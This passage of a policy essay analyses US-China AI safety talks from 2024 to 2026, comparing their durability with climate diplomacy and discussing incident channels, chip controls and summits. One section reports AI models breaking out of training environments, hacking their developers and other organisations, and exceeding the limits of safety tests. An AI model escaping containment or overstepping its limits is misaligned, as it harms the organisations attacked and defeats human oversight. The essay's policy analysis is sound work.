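According to Chow, former American officials defended the new talks in July by arguing that they would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may help win support for the talks in Washington, but it is based on the rivalry. It would give Chinese officials who read it good reason to send diplomats instead of engineers to the next meeting.

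### New York, September 2026

The first exchange took place on 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in space lent by the bank JPMorgan at its Manhattan headquarters. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has AI in its headline, but the text describes the day as a consultation on economic and trade issues and mentions AI only in the last sentence.

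China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations, then in their eighth round, according to Global Times. The ministry did not describe it as a continuation of the Geneva talks, which the foreign ministry had led.

Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent presented this as a way of communicating rather than anything like a treaty. He told reporters that it was "very important" to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. According to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites, the Americans also planned to raise AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and to ask laboratories in both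 countries to share information about threats.

Greer said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc called these controls the thing Beijing had "most consistently wanted reopened". Much as Kerry had, the American side was protecting the subject on which it wanted something and leaving out the one on which China did. Kerry, however, was trying to keep climate apart from Taiwan and human rights, whereas Greer was trying to separate two parts of AI policy.

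| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A meeting on AI alone | Part of trade consultations |
| American leads | Officials from the National Security Council and State Department | Treasury secretary and trade representative |
| Chinese leads | Foreign ministry department head | Vice-premier and trade negotiator |
| Chip controls | China objected; the US would not negotiate | Excluded, according to Greer |
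| What followed | No second round under Biden | Agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel within a week |

The Geneva meeting was the more separate of the two and produced less, probably in part because its negotiators were lower in rank. He Lifeng and Bessent ran their countries' most important negotiation and could take a proposal straight to their presidents, whereas Yang, Chhabra and Center could not settle much by themselves. The climate negotiators had the same difficulty in 2014 until Obama wrote to Xi. It also helped that He Lifeng and Bessent met four days before a summit, while Geneva had no such deadline.

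The drawback of the New York arrangement is that the people discussing AI incidents were also negotiating tariffs and rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need. The tariff truce and China's suspension of its rare-earth controls were both due to expire on 10 November. Nobody has reported that either side offered a trade concession in exchange for one on AI, but the negotiators could easily have made such a deal, and an outsider would have trouble spotting it.

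### What the presidents agreed

After the Washington summit, the two governments published results that included both the SI Dialogue and the AI incident channel. Earlier, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) had observed in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, only an American plan for an incident line.

Their wording differed slightly in the passages quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue and that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The Chinese government wrote that they had agreed to establish it and that the exchange would take place "in November 2026". Both said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, which commits neither side to acting on them.

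Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported the AI agreements alongside a two-month extension of the trade truce and a planned memorandum on military crisis communications. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the package as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". He was describing AI talks as one of several supports for the whole relationship, as Stern had once described climate.

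The Chinese foreign ministry took the same view. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue and similar arrangements. He said this would help AI develop for everyone's benefit and was also part of building the "strategic stability" that the presidents had agreed on, Xinhua's Japanese service reported. Guo was offering encouragement, whereas Wang Yi had given a warning in 2021. But Guo tied AI to the wider relationship just as firmly, and a government that uses talks to show that relations are good can also stop them in protest when relations worsen.

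### An incident channel without published rules

The AI incident channel is the more practical of the two agreements, but in mid-November much about it was still unsettled, or at least unpublished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Those details affect how separate the channel can be. If technical staff on each side have standing orders to send and answer alerts, the channel might keep working during a quarrel. If senior officials must approve each message, its reliability will depend on the state of the relationship. The military lines have had this problem. In February 2023, just after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon, Beijing refused the American defence secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart.

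Kelly and colleagues sensibly argue in the title of their article that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. By early December 2026, the governments had hardly begun to form one. In the three years since Biden and Xi first agreed to talks, they had publicly confirmed two sessions between officials, one in Geneva and one in New York.

### Bessent's speech

On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen, Bessent said in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations that the SI Dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of the technology.

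Unlike Kerry, who asked China to treat climate as a standalone issue, Bessent presented AI as one item in a relationship that would contain both cooperation and competition. "We should harbor no illusions about the differences between the United States and China," he said, and he spoke of reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". In the same speech, as The Straits Times reported it, he also covered tariff cuts, farm purchases, investment and the American trade deficit.

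### New chip restrictions three days before the summit

On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in other countries' data centres that use advanced American chips the companies could not buy. The rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which the department considers likely routes for illegal diversion to China, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

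The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS, part of the Commerce Department, normally writes such rules itself. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

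Bessent, who had led the AI talks with He Lifeng, also ran a department that wrote the new chip restrictions. The White House could keep the two subjects on separate agendas, but it had made the same person responsible for both. This has an advantage, since he can time a restriction so that it does less harm to the talks. But Chinese negotiators will find it hard to separate his safety proposals from his department's efforts to limit what China can build.

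Another irritant that week was an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. On 16 November a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the agreement would affect the summit. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, criticised "closed and exclusive" groupings in AI but said only that the two sides were in touch about the meeting, according to China News Service (2026).

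China's response to the chip rule was sharper, but neither the foreign ministry nor the commerce ministry threatened the AI dialogue. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised to take necessary measures. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus the two presidents had reached and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

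This restraint is telling because China had responded differently before. After the 2014 hacking charges, it closed the one working group that dealt with hacking. By that precedent, the AI dialogue was the natural choice to suspend in November 2026, because the chip rule was about access to AI. China instead went ahead with the summit, and Xi used it to ask for more communication on AI.

But China had other reasons to hold back. It was hosting APEC and wanted the summit to succeed. Ng reported that Xi met Trump at the airport, something he had done for no other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Suspending the dialogue would also have done Washington little harm, since there had been only one meeting and there was no programme of work to interrupt. The commerce ministry's threat was conditional, so China could still retaliate later.

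### What Xi and Trump said in Shenzhen

The presidents met for an hour on 19 November. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". In the same meeting, he said the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to the relationship. Trump said the United States did not support Taiwan independence.

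Bessent described a more specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved" in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be allowed to act on its own in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

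The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Xi's sentence about human control is broad enough to include them, so the two accounts are compatible, but they do not show that both governments made the same commitment. After Lima, each government published the promise about nuclear weapons. The public evidence for the wider promise about military AI is an American official's description in a television interview. Bessent also moved between "any military decisions" and "major" operations. Under the second wording, an army could let AI choose targets for a single drone without a person involved, which the first would rule out.

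Bessent told CNBC that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, and that there was "nothing to do with competition" in it. This is similar to Kerry's argument for climate, though Bessent applied it only to one agreement. In the same interview he defended the new limits on remote access and said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He added that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the best that China could buy because Trump had taken a "very firm line".

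If that is accurate, China got no relief on chips in return for its cooperation on AI risks. The United States also did not hold back new restrictions to protect the talks. On 24 November Caixin reported that Washington had added Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies, one of them linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, to its export blacklist.

### The November round

China had announced an exchange between officials for November, separate from the leaders' meeting. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri welcomed the September agreements in an opinion article for Caixin but did not mention that a new session had been held, and Caixin's caption still listed the next one for that month. By 5 December, neither government had publicly reported that the exchange had taken place.

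The AI dialogue may have met quietly. The White House could also count the Shenzhen summit as the exchange it had promised "by November", since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. Or the round may have been delayed for ordinary reasons, as the same officials were preparing that month for the summit and for the first meeting of a new trade board, held by video on 13 November. A delay of a few weeks would mean little, but if the dialogue has still not met by the spring, it will look much more like the second Geneva round, which never took place even though neither side cancelled it.

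Abiri pointed out that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, so he argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is a step in that direction, but it falls well short of requiring tests. Abiri thought that an idea now built into American policy was an obstacle to such requirements, and Trump's reluctance to add guardrails suggests that he was right. If so, American domestic politics limits what the AI talks can achieve more than any demand from Beijing does.

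### What opened the talks and what has not closed them

Wang Yi's view explains the start of the AI talks better than Kerry's. Biden and Xi agreed to the talks at a summit meant to stabilise relations, and Trump and Xi revived them at another. The 2026 talks also went through the officials who handled trade, which the thaw depended on. The two governments have never started AI talks while relations were bad, whereas Kerry and Xie issued their first climate statement a month after the row in Anchorage.

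Kerry's view fits better with what happened once the talks had begun. The Geneva meeting went ahead on the day of new tariffs, and the Shenzhen meeting three days after new chip restrictions. According to Bessent, the presidents did not discuss an espionage scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned that month. Both governments have shown that they can quarrel about AI chips and discuss AI risks in the same week. If the strongest version of Wang's claim were right, and cooperation could not outlast hostility elsewhere, we would expect the talks to have had more trouble.

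However, both presidents had decided to tolerate these disputes, and climate cooperation also survived several like them before August 2022. The AI talks have not yet faced a Taiwan crisis like the one that followed Pelosi's visit, or a collapse of the trade truce, which Ng reported would run until 10 January 2027. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but that assurance lasts only while both men remain in charge.

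If China again spared economic and trade talks in a crisis, as it did in August 2022, AI talks held by He Lifeng and Bessent as part of the trade consultations might survive, while a separate AI envoy would be sent home. Beijing could still drop AI from the agenda. In a new tariff war, this arrangement would instead put the AI talks at greater risk, because the officials responsible for AI would also be fighting over tariffs.

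## Is AI risk easier or harder to keep apart than climate?

Nobody knows how the AI talks would fare in a crisis like the one in August 2022. Comparing the two risks is the best guide, because some of the reasons climate talks were easy to stop may not apply to AI.

| Feature | Climate | AI | Effect on an AI channel's chances of lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon harm comes | Over decades | Some within months | Better, unless the harm itself starts the quarrel |
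| What the rivals compete over | Clean-energy goods | The dangerous technology itself | Worse |
| Effect of competition on the danger | Often lowers it | Often raises it | Worse |
| What talking reveals | Little of military use | Methods that can also make AI more capable | Worse |
| Cost of halting talks | Low | Low so far | Little different, unless the incident channel proves useful |
| Agreed scientific assessment | Yes | Only a beginning | Little different |
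| US parties | Opposed | Both have held talks; both want chip limits | Better |

### Harm within months

AI can cause trouble much faster than climate change. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment and hacked both the company and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Anthropic, another American developer, found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot also went beyond the limits of their safety tests.

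Such events can push governments to talk. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call Anthropic's 7 April announcement of its Mythos model the turning point for reviving the AI talks. Anthropic said Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue about five weeks later, though the thaw in relations had also made that easier.

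Fast harm can also start a crisis. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that a government with little time and little trust could mistake a malfunction for an attack. A drought carries no such risk, but a break-in by a runaway AI model looks much like one by a foreign intelligence service. The US–China channel on AI would then have to deal with the dispute itself, as the cyber working group did when China closed it in 2014.

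### A race for the dangerous technology

The United States and China compete to sell solar panels and electric cars, but they don't compete to emit carbon dioxide. With AI, each country wants to be the first to build the models that create the danger. Almost any measure against the other's AI industry therefore affects the technology under discussion in the talks. A week after the two countries' first AI talks, in Geneva, Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, wrote that it was "impossible to fully compartmentalise" such a dialogue, and expected export controls to remain a source of friction (RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024)).

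Competition made solar panels cheap, which reduced emissions whether or not the two governments were talking. In AI, competition may increase the risk. In a May 2026 policy memo, reported in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Anthropic argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush out products with less time for safety work, and both governments would hesitate to regulate. The company wanted tighter export controls to preserve the American lead. It competes with Chinese developers and would gain from such controls, but its point about rushing is still plausible. Competition also rewards some kinds of safety, because customers avoid unreliable products, but it gives companies less reason to prevent harm to people who are not their customers.

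Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that by October 2026 the leading Chinese models trailed their American rivals by only about 3% on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). If Anthropic is right, the pressure to rush was growing just as the talks restarted. That pressure makes talks more necessary without making either government more willing to hold them.

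### What talking gives away

American and Chinese officials could compare ways of cutting methane without helping each other's armed forces. AI specialists have to be more careful when comparing safety methods. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that many of these methods also make AI more capable. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, for instance, could also help train it to carry them out. Governments may also be more willing to use safer models in riskier settings.

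RAND cites the precedent of the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. It did not share it with China or Pakistan, partly because their experts had no history of working with Americans. RAND advises starting with less technical subjects, such as incident reporting, which Chinese AI regulations already require.

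In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Sheehan (2026) is willing to share more. He suggests that if a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety that precisely, so opponents of the talks can always claim that an exchange gave too much away.

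Talks also reveal how the other side is doing, which is why some former American officials want them. Chow reported that one of these officials, Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, spoke of learning how to exploit China's vulnerabilities.

### The cost of walking out

China lost little by suspending climate talks because its energy policy did not depend on them. A working AI incident channel would be different, since a government that stopped answering would probably stop receiving warnings too. But neither government has publicly reported using the channel yet, and neither would lose much by closing it.

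Washington has excluded advanced chips, which China wants, from the talks. China might also want access to the strongest American models to find flaws in its own software. About 150 organisations in 15 countries have joined Anthropic's programme for using Mythos in this way. But MacCarthy and Schonander, who want to keep such access off the agenda as well, note that the programme began without any Chinese institutions and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

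In August 2022 China went ahead with an audit agreement because its companies needed access to American stock markets. Talks that exclude everything China badly wants are easier to keep free of bargaining, but China has less reason to protect them in a crisis.

### Scientific assessment and party politics

Governments can rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess climate research for them. AI has no body of equal standing. The closest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Xiao proposes organising the US–China talks around the report's three categories of risk: misuse, malfunction and wider effects on society.

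The two countries already describe many of the dangers of AI in similar terms. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 44 government and company documents line by line in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and one of their main American sources was an executive order that Trump has since revoked. Similar wording also does not show that the two governments think a danger is equally likely. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told a Brookings event in October 2026 that the two countries saw the risks differently and lacked the data for arms control.

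The lack of an AI equivalent to the IPCC will make it harder to agree on what to do. It probably matters less for keeping a channel open, because the IPCC existed throughout all three breaks in climate cooperation and prevented none of them.

American party politics accounted for 70 of the 73 months the climate channel was closed. The official AI talks look less vulnerable to party politics, since Biden started them and Trump revived them, albeit after a gap. David Edelman, a former US official, described this as "nonpartisan continuity" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

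Both parties also support limiting what China can buy. MacCarthy (2026) reported in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, supported new chip restrictions in the Senate's annual defence bill, and that the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, apparently did too. An election is therefore less likely to end AI talks than climate talks, but it is also unlikely to remove these limits, which are the main source of friction.

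One of the measures would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. A president might then be unable to time restrictions to suit the talks, and Congress could disrupt the talks against his wishes, as Pelosi did with the climate talks.

### Whether to keep chips out of the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander want government specialists to meet regularly and exchange what they know, without either side making concessions in return. The specialists would discuss three subjects: cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Export controls would be discussed in a separate forum. They also say Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, since that is the purpose of export controls.

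Their model is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. They argue that the US and China each had their own reasons for the policy and negotiated only when and how to announce it. Like the climate targets of 2014, such agreements can survive a quarrel between the two governments, but they may change little about what either one does.

Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". He expects each country to make the most important decisions domestically, for its own security. Talks would help both sides learn to test and control their models, and would show each what the other was doing. Without that information, he argues, leaders will assume the other side is ignoring safety in order to win. American specialists could not take Chinese assurances on trust, but a long technical discussion would show them whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a risk.

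Sheehan's approach resembles the view that domestic interests did more than talks to cut emissions. But clean energy earned China money, whereas an AI company that delays a model for more tests may lose customers to a faster rival. Self-interest is therefore likely to do less to reduce AI risk, and Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough.

Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China at Biden's National Security Council, also wants talks that deal only with safety, but in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* he combines them with "maximum pressure". He thinks much tighter chip controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, which would give China a reason to accept limits on AI. His plan separates safety from chips only on the agenda, because it relies on chip controls to change China's position.

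The journalist Sebastian Mallaby favours an explicit bargain in which Washington would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. Unlike the other proposals, this would give China something to lose. Sheehan rejects such bargaining because safety work takes sustained effort, and a government that did it only as a concession would do it badly. The benefits of linking issues also depend on each side noticing when the other cheats, and half-hearted safety testing would be very hard to detect from abroad.

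Several Chinese writers argue that the AI talks cannot be separated from technology restrictions. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, wrote that American efforts to block China's progress were "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". After the Geneva meeting, experts cited in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) called it crucial for Washington to abandon "technological protectionism". This is Wang Yi's oasis argument, and it is stronger for AI than for climate because chips determine which models China can build, whereas the dispute over Taiwan has no bearing on emissions.

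Xiao, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University, makes a milder, more practical version of the case. She argues that the main obstacles are political and that both governments should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington did the opposite in November. In the week before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department said it was finalising its rule on remote access to chips, as MacCarthy reported, and issued the rule three days before the presidents met. The presidents discussed AI anyway, which counts against the strongest Chinese claims. But by 5 December neither government had reported the officials' November session, so Xiao may still be right about technical talks.

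Poor planning may also be part of the trouble. Ryan Hass of Brookings called the 2024 Geneva meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. If he is right, settling the agenda beforehand could have prevented some of what Americans saw as an attempt to bring chips into safety talks.

### Thirteen people's ratings

In 2026, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked 13 people which subjects an official AI dialogue could usefully take up. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six were participants in unofficial AI safety dialogues. They gave each of 12 topics two ratings from 1 to 5, one for the chance of meaningful progress and one for its importance in reducing serious risks.

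Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics: nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were nuclear risk, biosecurity controls on models, the danger from non-state actors, and AI that helps people make weapons, including biological and chemical ones.

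A sample this small shows very little. If one of the seven officials had changed a rating from 1 to 5, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.6 points on the five-point scale, which could easily move a topic from below the midpoint to above it. Kimmel also found the participants through his own contacts and referrals, so they do not represent former officials or AI experts in general. The poll does not show what Chinese officials would accept.

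The gap between the groups is plausible, since the former officials had sat through talks that failed. But people who join unofficial AI dialogues probably already believe in them. The choice of topics is more persuasive because Xiao, as well as MacCarthy and Schonander, separately reached similar conclusions. They also favour starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the danger can come from criminals or terrorists whom neither government wants to help.

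### Are unofficial AI exchanges sturdier?

Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, argues that AI research exchange survived the political freeze of 2025 but climate cooperation did not. One reason, Li writes in the China Focus prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, is that climate cooperation depended on leaders and their envoys, while AI exchange never did.

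His main example is the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, which began in October 2019. There have been twelve rounds, and the dialogue continued through the pandemic, the trade war, the Taiwan crisis of 2022 and two changes of US president. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, pay for it. The participants have produced a glossary of AI terms with American and Chinese definitions side by side, last updated in January 2026.

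The dialogue's survival is evidence that experts can keep talking through a crisis. But Li compares unofficial AI exchanges with official climate talks. Climate also had unofficial (Track II) dialogue, which continued when official talks stopped. Xie and Podesta met in 2020, during Trump's first term, and unofficial meetings took place during the 2022 suspension. The official AI talks lapsed after a single session in Geneva. Unofficial contact outlasted official talks in both fields, so the difference Li describes may have little to do with AI.

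The AI exchanges may still be stronger than the climate exchanges. A fair comparison is not yet possible because the public record is too limited to show how often unofficial climate meetings took place after January 2025 or what they produced.

AI exchange probably depends on leaders too. Xiao, whose centre runs the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue, wrote in September 2026 that Chinese and American researchers had "increasingly limited" opportunities to meet directly. She wanted them to be able to meet without fearing for their future travel or academic exchanges. Li himself notes that Chinese AI institutions are closer to the state than their Western counterparts. Private funding for meetings cannot get researchers visas or protect them from suspicion at home.

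A dialogue also survives more easily when it commits nobody to anything. Li concedes that the research rarely reaches policymakers and that the American standards agency has no procedure for using the glossary. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October that official talks mattered because they showed that Beijing approved of engagement.

### One pair of countries, a few episodes

The climate channel was open during only one severe crisis over Taiwan, and China closed it. Someone who started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely would now put the chance that such a crisis closes a channel at two in three, but with a 95% range from 16% to 99%. The eight measures that China announced in August 2022 count as one case because they all came from one decision.

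AI and climate also differ in at least seven ways, so if the AI channel survives the next crisis, nobody will be able to tell whether the reason was faster harm, agreement between the US parties or something else. Counting the features that make AI easier or harder than climate to keep apart from rivalry won't settle the comparison either, because one feature may matter more than all the rest.

Other cases add a little evidence. Kimmel notes that China also pulled back from contacts after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese jet in 2001, but both crises involve the same two countries. During the Cold War, a different pair of rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, did cooperate on nuclear safety. McGuire points out, however, that their nuclear negotiations had produced nothing substantive before the Cuban missile crisis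 of 1962, and that Chinese leaders have never been through anything similar. Writers also tend to choose Cold War examples in which cooperation worked.

Xi has led China during every episode since 2013, so the record cannot separate what Chinese governments generally do from what he has chosen to do.
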